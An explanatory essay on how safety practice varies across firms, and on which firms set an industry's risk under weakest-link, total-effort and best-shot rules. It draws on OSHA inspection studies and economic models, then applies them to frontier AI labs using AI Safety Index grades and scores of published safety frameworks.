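# Laggard firms and the spread of safety practice across an industry

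## Why the spread of safety practice matters

Firms in the same industry often differ greatly in how carefully they manage danger. One chemical plant might inspect its valves every month and stop production when a reading looks wrong, while another acts only after a leak. These differences affect where efforts to reduce an industry's harm should go. A regulator with a fixed number of inspectors can send them to the typical firm, the largest firms or the worst one, and the right choice depends on which firms cause the harm.

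The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, has to make this choice with very few inspectors. *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026) reports that the union federation AFL-CIO counted 1,651 federal and state inspectors for 12 million workplaces. At that staffing, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit every workplace in its jurisdiction once.

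OSHA's main way of targeting the worst workplaces outside construction is its Site-Specific Targeting programme, under which it lists workplaces with high injury rates and inspects some of them. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied the lists from 2001 to 2010, when OSHA often chose at random which listed workplaces to inspect. It reports an average of 12.8 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers at the roughly 3,500 workplaces at the top of each year's list, counting only injuries that led to days off, restricted work or a transfer. The private-sector average was 2.3. An inspection cut serious injuries by 9 percent over the next five years.

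Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes estimates of what the same number of inspections could have achieved at other workplaces on the lists. Inspecting the workplaces with the most injuries over several past years would have averted 1.9 times as many injuries as OSHA's actual programme did. Inspecting those where a statistical model predicted the most injuries would have averted 2.1 times as many, and those where it predicted the largest effect from a visit, 2.2 times. Part of the gain may come from using a different measure. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, whereas the model predicted the number of injuries, which brings in large workplaces with less extreme rates.

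Two limitations weaken these results somewhat. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary from the trial's funder, reports a 4 percent reduction among inspected workplaces in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, just short of statistical significance (p=0.07). Every workplace in the comparison already had a high injury rate, so the trial does not show whether some inspectors would have done more good at typical firms.

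### How far apart firms in one industry are

The most detailed evidence on differences between firms concerns productivity and management rather than safety. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) surveys this evidence. In the average narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much output as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. These industries are about as specific as saw-blade manufacturing, the example in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson 2012), so the plants being compared make similar products. In China and India the ratio is above five to one.

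The gaps also last. A plant's productivity in one year predicts its productivity in the next with a coefficient of about 0.6 to 0.8, so a plant 10 percent behind its industry this year will on average be 6 to 8 percent behind next year. If the gap kept closing at that pace, between a fifth and a half of it would remain after three years. Less productive plants are also more likely to close, but many survive for a long time.

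The productivity gap between plants has not narrowed since 1987. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024), a plant at the 75th percentile of the average US manufacturing industry produced about 2.6 times as much per hour worked in 2021 as one at the 25th. The same figures imply a ratio of about 2.3 in 1987. Industries vary a good deal around that average. When productivity is measured as output from all inputs combined, the ratio among beverage makers moved between 1.8 and 3.3 over the period, while among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers it stayed between 1.2 and about 1.5. An assessor can't assume an industry's gap is wide or narrow without measuring it.

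Management is more like safety than productivity is, because it concerns what people in a firm do all day. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Interviewers who knew nothing about the firm's finances telephoned plant managers, who did not know the firm was being scored. They asked open questions, such as how the firm promoted people, and pressed for examples until they could judge what it really did. At 64 of the firms, a second interviewer called a different manager, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73.

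Differences between countries accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in scores, while differences between firms in the same country and industry accounted for about 56 percent. Measurement error made up about a quarter of all the variation. Even if all of that error fell within the 56 percent, real differences between direct peers would still account for 31 percent of the variation.

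The low end of the distribution is the most relevant part for safety. Seven percent of firms scored two or less, which means they had ineffective targets and hardly any monitoring of processes or people. When Bloom and Van Reenen excluded these firms, the gap in average scores between American and French firms disappeared, and the gap between American and British firms shrank by more than half. The French gap therefore came from a small group of very badly managed firms, though someone who saw only the averages might have concluded that the typical French firm needed help.

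To explain why such firms survive, Bloom and Van Reenen point to weak competition and to family firms that hand control to the eldest son. Among firms with either feature, 9.7 percent scored two or less for management, against 2.9 percent of the rest. These are correlations, though NBER's *Bossonomics?* also reports that badly managed firms are rarer in highly competitive markets.

That finding may not carry over to safety. Competitors can drive out a badly managed firm because it bears the losses from its own management, whereas weak safety practice often harms others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers how insurance might discipline AI developers, argues that competition gives each developer a strong incentive to cut corners, because its competitors would bear most of the cost of an accident. If that is right, a market that removes badly run firms could leave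 careless ones in business, or even reward them for a while.

### Practice, promise and outcome

Safety practice is the testing, safeguards, security and oversight a firm uses to prevent harm. It is easy to confuse with what the firm promises and with the harm that results.

A restaurant's handbook might tell staff to check the fridge temperature twice a day. The handbook is a promise, whether the cook checks the fridge is practice, and whether customers fall ill is the outcome. The cook can skip the check for a year without making anyone sick, while a careful kitchen next door can poison a whole table with one bad delivery of oysters. Someone who read both handbooks would think the kitchens equally safe, and someone who counted sick customers would think the careless one safer.

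When OSHA chooses workplaces to inspect by injury rate alone, its inspectors visit many firms that turn out to comply fully, which the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* calls "sheep in wolves' clothing". They also miss firms whose low rates come from inaccurate reporting, or whose hazards haven't yet seriously hurt anyone. The agency's current criteria partly address this. According to Claims Journal (2025), the grounds for inspection include an injury rate markedly below the industry average and a failure to file injury data.

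Outcomes are an even worse guide to a firm's safety when disasters are rare. In an industry that has never had a catastrophe, the firm most likely to cause one has the same record as every other firm.

A few more terms describe how practice varies across an industry. Suppose five firms make the same product, and someone has managed to score their safety practice out of 100:

| Firm | Safety practice | Share of users |
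| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 45% |
| B | 75 | 30% |
| C | 70 | 15% |
| D | 60 | 8% |
| E | 20 | 2% |

The median firm, the one in the middle of the ranking, is C. The floor is the weakest firm's level of practice, here 20. A laggard is a firm whose practice is well below that of the typical firm. E is clearly a laggard and D probably isn't, though there is no exact cutoff. Dispersion is how far apart the firms are, measured here by either the range from best to worst (60 points) or the gap between median and floor (50 points).

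The last column is a rough measure of exposure, or how much a firm's practice can affect the world. Exposure depends on a firm's users, its market share and the capability of its product. If E's product could do something dangerous that no other product could, 2 percent would badly understate E's exposure.

### Frontier AI labs

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their models are general-purpose, so one system can write text, produce software and answer scientific questions. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. Many others depend on a lab without dealing with it directly. The Australian Public Service, for instance, has adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot,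 an assistant that runs on OpenAI's models.

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will test for and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework is a promise, and *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues from the text of OpenAI's framework that the public cannot rely on it to prevent harm. OpenAI may do more in practice than its framework requires. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that at least three of the nine AI companies it grades had no published framework.

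Labs also differ in how they release their models. Some keep a model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet, so the lab can watch for misuse and cut off a user. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall the copies, and whoever runs one can try to strip out the safeguards, so the developer's own count of users is a poor measure of exposure.

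### Which firms matter most

On one view, a single careless firm can undo other firms' safety work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, argues that strong security at one company gives limited protection if bad actors can exploit a competitor's vulnerable system. Someone who wants help with a crime will go to whichever firm refuses least, however small it is. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* similarly argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other developers could still release dangerous ones.

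*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reaches the same view for a different reason. It warns that one developer's carelessness "could devastate the entire industry", and compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. The damage to the industry comes from lost public trust and the political reaction. This gives careful firms a good commercial reason to worry about the laggard, but it does not imply that the laggard causes most of the harm to the public, because an accident with small direct effects could still ruin the industry's reputation.

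The opposing view is that most harm comes from the firms with the most users or the most capable systems. Everyday harms such as faulty advice should grow with the number of people who receive it, so a modest flaw in a dominant product can do more harm than a severe flaw in one that few people use. Capability matters more for the gravest harms, because even a careless lab cannot leak or misuse an ability that its models don't have. Bengio and colleagues limit their report to risks at the frontier of capability, following the declaration governments issued at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

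If harm falls evenly on users, the relevant figure for the five firms above is average practice weighted by share of users, which is 74.2. Raising E from 20 to 60 increases that average by 0.8 points, while a two-point improvement at A increases it by 0.9. But if the harm comes from an attacker who seeks out the weakest safeguards, improving A does not help, and the same improvement at E triples the level of protection the attacker meets.

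The two views therefore differ on the aggregation rule, which is how the practices of separate firms combine into the risk of the whole industry. Under the weakest-link rule, total safety equals that of the least careful firm. Under the total-effort rule, it depends on the sum of all firms' efforts, and under the best-shot rule, it depends only on the most careful firm. One industry can follow different rules for different harms, so both views could be correct about AI, one for criminal misuse and the other for bad medical advice.

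An assessment should first work out how the particular harm depends on safety practices across firms. It should then measure exposure and safety practices across the industry, including practices at the weakest firms. Assessors can test the supposed relationship by tracing past losses to the firms they came from. They should choose between inspection, legislation, insurance and industry commitments last, because a remedy that improves practice at the median firm may not improve it at the weakest.

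## How to work out which firms set the risk

Economists developed the weakest-link, total-effort and best-shot rules to study public goods, benefits such as flood defences that people get whether or not they contribute. They had usually assumed the total-effort rule, under which the supply of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added the other two. The weakest-link rule tends to apply when each person looks after one link of a chain, and the best-shot rule when many people pursue the same prize and a single success is enough for everybody.

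*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2002) applied the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. In the table, x₁ and x₂ are the efforts of two parties, and F is the effort that counts. The city walls example is Varian's.

| Rule | Effort that counts | City wall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total effort | F = x₁ + x₂ | One wall, whose strength depends on the builders' combined work |
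| Weakest link | F = min(x₁, x₂) | One wall of uneven height, where only the lowest point matters |
| Best shot | F = max(x₁, x₂) | Several walls, where only the highest matters |

Many real systems fall between these cases. Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* gave a formula for the range between total effort and weakest link. The formula is a weighted sum of the contributions, where each weight depends on the contribution's rank from smallest to largest. The result is the simple sum if every weight is one, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the others zero. Weights that shrink as contributions get larger would suit an industry where the worst firm matters most but the others matter too.

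### Who makes the effort

Varian assumes that each party acts in its own interest. A party gains v if the system works and puts in x units of effort at a cost of c each, so its expected payoff is P(F)v − cx, where P(F) is the probability that the system works. Each extra unit of effort raises that probability by less than the one before, so a party working alone adds effort until another unit would cost more than it is worth. A party with a lower benefit-cost ratio, v/c, stops sooner.

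Suppose two firms share a system and each gains v = 100 if it works. A unit of effort costs c = 1 for the low-cost firm and c = 20 for the high-cost firm. With effort F, the chance that the system works is P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so each unit of effort cuts the chance of failure by 63 percent. A firm working alone stops when the chance of failure has fallen to c/v, which is 1 percent for the low-cost firm, after 4.6 units of effort, and 20 percent for the high-cost firm, after 1.6 units.

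Under the total-effort rule, the low-cost firm supplies all 4.6 units, and the high-cost firm supplies nothing because it already has more protection than it would pay for. This is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm can gain by changing its own effort. In Varian's general result, the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio sets the reliability of the system and everyone else free rides. That party does too little because it ignores what others gain from its work. It may also be the wrong party to do the work, since a firm with a lot to lose can end up doing all of it even though another firm could do it more cheaply.

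Varian finds the same division of labour under the best-shot rule. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) find a less stable result when identical parties choose at the same time. When one party protects the system, the others have a reason to stop, but when nobody protects it, each has a reason to start again.

Under the weakest-link rule, any effort the low-cost firm makes beyond the high-cost firm's 1.6 units does not improve reliability, so both supply 1.6 units and the system fails 20 percent of the time. Lower levels of effort are also equilibria if both firms choose the same level, because neither gains by raising its effort alone, but Varian treats the highest one as the likely outcome because both firms prefer it. The firm with the lowest benefit-cost ratio therefore sets the system's reliability.

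If a third firm joins with the same stake but a unit of effort costs it 40, the chance of failure stays at 1 percent under the total-effort rule but rises to 40 percent under the weakest-link rule. Varian shows that this pattern holds generally when parties differ in their costs. A larger group is likely to include someone with a lower cost than any existing member, which helps under total effort, and someone with a higher cost, which hurts under weakest link. If all the parties are identical, adding more of them doesn't change weakest-link reliability. Under the weakest-link rule, then, the harm comes from differences among firms, and a bigger industry is worse mainly because it is likely to contain a more extreme laggard.

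In Varian's model, all the parties suffer when the system fails. In an industry where the harm falls on the public, v includes only the firm's own losses, such as lost customers, fines and damage to its reputation. Two equally skilled firms could then have very different levels of safety practice because one has less to lose.

The weakest-link rule gives the laggard a lot of influence, but it also discourages free riding. A party that reduces its effort lowers its own protection, whereas under the other rules someone else may make up the difference. Hirshleifer therefore expected undersupply to be mildest under weakest link and worst under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, using players who moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

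That optimism depends on the parties knowing a lot about each other. Varian finds that identical parties under the weakest-link rule can reach the level of effort that is best for the group. But in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg show that if each party knows only its own costs, even the best equilibrium is inefficient. Doubt about others can also destroy cooperation. Grossklags and colleagues point out that a small chance that each party gives up can add up to a large chance that at least one does. If each of 20 firms has a 5 percent chance of giving up, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. A careful firm that expects this has little reason to spend money on shared protection.

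### Liability and standards of care

The rule also affects which kind of liability works. Under strict liability, a party pays for the damage from a failure however careful it was. Varian first considers making the party with the lowest cost of effort strictly liable to the other under the total-effort rule. That party bears the whole loss, so it makes the right amount of effort for the two together. The other party is compensated for any failure and so makes no effort, which does no harm because the low-cost party should be doing all the work anyway.

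Under the weakest-link rule, a party that makes no effort ruins the system for everyone. Varian concludes that strict liability is generally inadequate there and that courts need a negligence rule, under which a party pays for a failure only if it fell short of the level of due care the court sets. If the other party meets that standard, a party below it gains from every extra unit of effort until it reaches the standard, and gains nothing from going further. For the two firms above, the best common level of effort leaves a 10.5 percent chance of failure, about half the 20 percent they would reach without a standard. That is still well above the 1 percent the low-cost firm would choose if it were the only firm, because each improvement costs both firms money.

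Varian's objection to strict liability depends on the compensated party's own effort making a difference. It has less force when the victims are members of the public who could not have prevented the failure. Even then, a due-care standard has another advantage, because it gives firms a level of care to aim for when several levels are stable. An AI law that sets minimum tests for every lab would be a standard of this kind.

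### Five firms and three kinds of harm

The parties in Varian's analysis all work on one system, but firms in an industry often run separate systems, whose risks combine in other ways. The five firms below are invented. Firm 3 is the median firm and Firm 5 is the laggard.

| Firm | Chance of a serious accident in a year | Users (millions) | Harms a year per million users | Misuse attempts stopped |
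| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 500 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 1% | 300 | 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 150 | 2 | 90% |
| 4 | 3% | 40 | 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 20% |

**Accidents.** If accidents at different firms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 minus the chance that every firm avoids one:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

For these firms, the industry's chance is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90), or 16.1 percent. Cutting Firm 5's chance from 10 percent to 3 percent lowers the industry's chance to 9.6 percent. Halving the median firm's chance lowers it only to 15.3 percent, and halving the chance at all four of the better firms lowers it only to 13.1 percent.

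When the individual chances are small, the industry's chance is close to their sum, here 17 percent. A cut of one percentage point therefore lowers the industry's chance by nearly the same amount at any firm, about 0.9 points at Firm 5 and 0.8 at Firm 1, so this is not quite a weakest-link result. Firm 5 matters most because it has the most risk to remove, and probably because its first improvements are cheap. If they turned out to be very expensive, the money might do more good elsewhere.

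The result also depends on whether accidents at different firms are independent. Suppose the same kinds of shock hit every firm, and any shock that causes an accident at a careful firm also causes one at every less careful firm. Firm 5 alone would then determine the chance of at least one accident, which would be 10 percent. The formula counts every accident equally, whatever its size. If an accident at Firm 1 would be far larger, an assessor should multiply each firm's chance of an accident by the expected size of that accident and add the results.

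**Everyday harm.** When harm grows with use, each firm's contribution is its number of users times its harm rate. The five firms here contribute 500, 300, 300, 120 and 100 harms a year, for a total of 1,320. Firm 5 has the highest rate by far but causes the fewest harms. Cutting its rate to 3 per million would prevent 70 harms a year, while halving Firm 1's rate would prevent 250.

Firm 5's users still have good reason to complain, because each faces ten times the risk of a Firm 1 user. Firm 5's share of the total harm is small only because it has few users. With 50 million users and the same harm rate, it would cause as much harm as Firm 1.

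**Misuse.** Suppose attackers know how good each firm's safeguards are and can use any firm. They all go to Firm 5, where 80 of every 100 attempts succeed. Better safeguards at the other four firms would not reduce that number. If Firm 5 blocked 80 percent of attempts, only 20 would succeed, but further improvement there would achieve nothing unless Firm 4 improved as well.

The result depends heavily on attackers being able to choose a firm. If they were spread across firms in the same proportions as ordinary users and didn't switch, only about 7 attempts in 100 would succeed. An attacker who tries every firm once may get through even if the weakest firm stops the attempt. If the outcomes are independent, this attacker succeeds at least once 87 percent of the time. Raising the share of attempts that Firm 5 stops to 80 percent only reduces that to 48 percent, and an improvement at any firm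 helps a little against this kind of attacker.

### When the firm that errs is not a laggard

The formula for accidents also applies to decisions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want to act only if it would do good overall, but each judges this with some error. If the action is harmful, one person who is too optimistic is enough to make it happen.

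Let V* be the true value of the action, which is negative here, and let F now stand for the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that one agent wrongly judges the action to be good is p = 1 − F(−V*). With N agents making independent errors, the chance that at least one does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts rises to about 50 percent with four agents and 58 percent with five. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

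Here, unlike in the accident case, all the agents may be equally careful, and the one who causes the harm may just have made the largest error that time. In that case, an inspector looking for a persistent laggard would not find one. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote, which depends on the median judgement rather than the most optimistic one. Agents who cannot communicate could instead demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, where the true values vary as much as the errors do, each of two agents should act only if its estimate of the value is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1.

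Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour such caution, since people who acted against the views of their peers have also done a lot of good. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that some extra boldness was useful.

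The mathematics still holds despite this objection, but it applies most directly to actions that are harmful and hard to reverse, such as releasing a dangerous open-weight model. Firms that rely on the same tests would also tend to make the same errors, so the risk from ten of them might be lower than the formula gives for ten firms judging independently.

### Four questions for choosing a rule

An assessor can usually find the right calculation for a particular harm by asking four questions.

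| Question | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can users or attackers switch firms? | For deliberate misuse, look for the weakest safeguards on offer | Count the attempts at each firm separately |
| Does the harm grow with use? | Multiply users by harm rate and add up the firms | Combine the firms' chances of an accident |
| Does one failure spread? | Add the damage a firm's failure does elsewhere | Count only the damage at that firm |
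| Is the weak firm capable enough to cause the harm? | Keep it in the calculation | Leave it out and look at the weakest firm that is capable |

Switching matters most when someone deliberately chooses a target or tool. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, give the example of a burglar alarm with a sign outside the house. The sign protects the owner but sends burglars to houses without alarms. If burglars cannot tell which houses have alarms, an alarm no longer sends them next door and may deter burglary across the neighbourhood.

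Grossklags and colleagues model a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker always hits the least protected party and leaves the rest unharmed. Each party wants to be slightly safer than the worst one, and together they usually spend more on protection than is best for the group. A central planner would do better to leave one party exposed as a decoy. That advice does not apply to AI misuse, because the attacker uses the weak firm to harm someone else. The careful firms may escape blame, but the public still gets only the weakest firm's level of protection.

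Ordinary users may also switch, often for reasons other than safety, such as price. If they move to a laggard, its share of everyday harm grows with its user numbers. An assessor should recalculate the total whenever market shares change substantially.

Kunreuther and Heal's main example of how failures spread is an airline that accepts luggage from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 had started its journey on another airline. Suppose that without screening, an airline has a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own luggage, and that screening costs 95. If the other airline also screens, screening saves an expected 100, so it is worth doing. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of passing on a bomb. The expected benefit of screening then falls to 80, because the airline that screens might lose the plane anyway. Either both airlines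 will screen or neither will, and if neither does, each faces an expected loss of 280.

The risk that others pose to a protected party depends heavily on how far damage can travel. A bomb in a suitcase destroys one plane, but an intruder who breaks into one computer may be able to reach every other computer on the network. If nine of ten parties are unprotected and each of the nine has a 20 percent chance of passing on damage, Kunreuther and Heal's formulas put the protected party's chance of harm from the others at 18 percent in the airline case and 87 percent in the network case. Fire in a block of flats falls between the two, because it usually damages only the nearest floors.

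Where failures can spread between firms, improvements at a few firms can sometimes lead the rest to improve too. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, describe the smallest group of firms whose investment would lead all the others to invest, and show that working through this group is also the cheapest way to get every firm to invest. The group isn't necessarily made up of the weakest firms.

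Spreading and switching can also occur together. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) examines networks where better security at one party lowers the risk of contagion for others but pushes attackers towards them. Dividing control among more parties tends to produce too much spending on security when they depend on each other weakly, but a moderate division produces far too little when they depend on each other strongly. An assessor therefore cannot assume that competing firms will spend too little.

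Damage from one AI developer's accident can also spread through a loss of public trust. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that, in the extreme case, this could cause a new "AI winter", in which the industry contracts or collapses and consumers lose the benefits of AI for a generation.

A laggard firm's safeguards do not affect the risk of a particular crime if its models are not capable enough to help with it. If only Firms 1, 2 and 3 have models that could help, the weakest relevant safeguard is Firm 3's, which stops 90 percent of attempts. Firm 5's poor safeguards matter for that crime only once its models become good enough, so the firms that set the risk can change with every new release.

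*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a model in which the leader alone sets the risk. Two firms compete to build more capable AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. The threshold represents things like the state of AI safety research or how well prepared institutions are. A disaster becomes possible once the leader's capability passes the threshold, and the risk depends on how far past it the leader has gone. However, neither firm can change the threshold through its own safety practice, so the model cannot show whether a careful leader is more dangerous than a careless firm slightly behind it.

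### What the wrong rule costs

Suppose a regulator can afford only one of three projects for the five invented firms. It can bring Firm 5 up to Firm 4's level, halve failures at the median firm, or halve failures at the largest firm. Halving a firm's failures means halving its accident risk, its harm rate and the number of successful misuse attempts there.

| Project | Chance of an accident at any firm | Everyday harms a year | Misuse attempts that succeed when attackers choose freely |
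| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.1% | 1,320 | 80% |
| Bring Firm 5 up to Firm 4's level | 9.6% | 1,250 | 20% |
| Halve failures at Firm 3 | 15.3% | 1,170 | 80% |
| Halve failures at Firm 1 | 15.7% | 1,070 | 80% |

A regulator who targets the laggard to reduce everyday harm prevents 70 harms when it could have prevented 250. Even closing Firm 5 would prevent at most 100. If the concern is misuse, working with the largest firm achieves nothing, although that firm's own figures would improve. The median firm is never the best choice here, but a programme to raise typical practice could easily spend most of its money on firms like it.

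A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and demand effort from everyone when one success would be enough. Grossklags and colleagues note that a policy of full protection for every party wastes resources under the best-shot rule, and that people may come to ignore it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, place some AI research under this rule, such as methods for proving mathematically that software behaves as intended. If one team finds a method that works, everyone can use it, which is a reason to concentrate resources on the most promising teams.

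The same report applies the weakest-link rule to basic safety capabilities and monitoring, which it says every country that develops or deploys AI needs. It treats shared standards for safety assessment as a matter of total effort, since developers might otherwise move to places with looser rules. Blomquist and colleagues warn that governments would waste time negotiating international agreements on measures that single organisations can carry out, or pressing individual firms to solve problems that need coordination between countries.

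## How to measure the spread of practice among AI labs

The calculations above require a score for each firm's safety practice, which AI labs do not publish. Several outside groups have tried to produce one by grading the labs against lists of criteria. This involves choosing indicators and firms, gathering evidence and scoring it. The results should include the median, lowest score and range as well as the ranking, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the firms are.

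The broadest attempt to measure practice across AI labs is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains, and not all of them measure safety practice. The risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, the safety frameworks domain covers promises, and the current harms domain largely covers outcomes, such as how well models do on standard sets of safety questions. Someone interested in a particular harm should pick out the relevant indicators before looking at any firm's overall score.

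The institute chose firms mainly for the capability of their models. It also requires at least one firm each from North America, Europe and Asia, which helps explain why the French company Mistral joined the Index in this edition. DeepSeek stayed in although it had none of the ten most capable models at the time of selection. For harms that need a highly capable model, the relevant firm with the weakest safety practices may be neither Mistral nor DeepSeek.

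The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and a survey, which five of the nine firms answered. They could not verify the companies' claims. They also left out some important practices, including how much a lab spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

Even public information is easy to miss. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared their own search for information on six AI companies with an AI agent's. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 of 100 indicators per company, and the researchers found information the agent had missed on eight.

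Seven outside experts gave the firms letter grades in each domain of the Safety Index, though not every expert graded every domain. The experts could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. They could therefore ignore an indicator that revealed little about a particular firm, but nobody else can reproduce their grades. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

Wan and colleagues used a stricter method. Two people independently scored each of 100 yes-or-no indicators, and they agreed on 89 percent of 1,300 judgements. That is reassuring, but it is easier to agree on whether a company has disclosed something than on whether its safeguards are good.

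### What the AI Safety Index found

The table gives overall scores from the two most recent editions.

| Firm | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33 |

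In Summer 2026 the median score was 0.88, the mean 1.27 and the range 2.33. The median firm, the Chinese company Z.ai, earned a D-. Its score was much closer to the lowest (0.55 points away) than to the highest (1.78 points away). The mean is higher than the median because three firms scored well above the rest.

This is quite different from the invented industry at the start, which had four reasonable firms and one careless one. Mistral is at the bottom, but it is debatable whether it counts as a laggard, since the typical firm is not much better. Raising Mistral to the median would only give it a D-. The experts graded against absolute standards, so the low marks are not just a result of ranking the firms against each other.

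The overall scores also hide large differences between domains.

| Domain | Best grade | Median grade | Lowest grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D- |

Existential safety covers plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Six of the nine firms got an F in this domain, so the median grade was also an F. In current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, while Meta got a D- despite ranking fourth overall. A regulator who used the overall ranking to decide which firms to visit about current harms would choose Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud over Meta, which has a worse grade in that domain and whose services have billions of users.

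### Safety frameworks and the peer ceiling

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded only published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

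Stelling and colleagues also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a firm would get if it adopted the best practice found at any competitor on every criterion. Let s be a firm's score on one criterion and w the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to one. Then:

Firm's overall score = sum of (w × s) over all criteria

Peer ceiling = sum of (w × highest s at any firm) over all criteria

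Suppose there are two equally weighted criteria. One firm scores 90 percent on the first and 10 percent on the second, and another scores the reverse. Each firm's overall score is 50 percent, but the peer ceiling is 90 percent. For the 12 real frameworks, the ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
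| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The gap is largest in governance, which includes who can stop a release and who checks that staff follow the rules. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median firm scored zero. Seven of the 12 firms scored zero for internal audit. Banks and nuclear operators have long had such arrangements, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem may be getting AI firms to adopt them. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored below the median for governance, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the low scores.

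Pressing weak firms to imitate strong ones may help less with risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The strong firms have not worked out how to do this either, and even a firm that copied the best answer to every question in this area would score only 39 percent.

The peer ceiling shows that, for each criterion, some company was willing to publish a commitment at that level. This weakens the excuse that no company could reasonably make such a promise. It does not show that one firm could carry out all of these commitments together, or that a practice that works at one company would work at another. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework described a process, so a firm could score well with a badly designed process.

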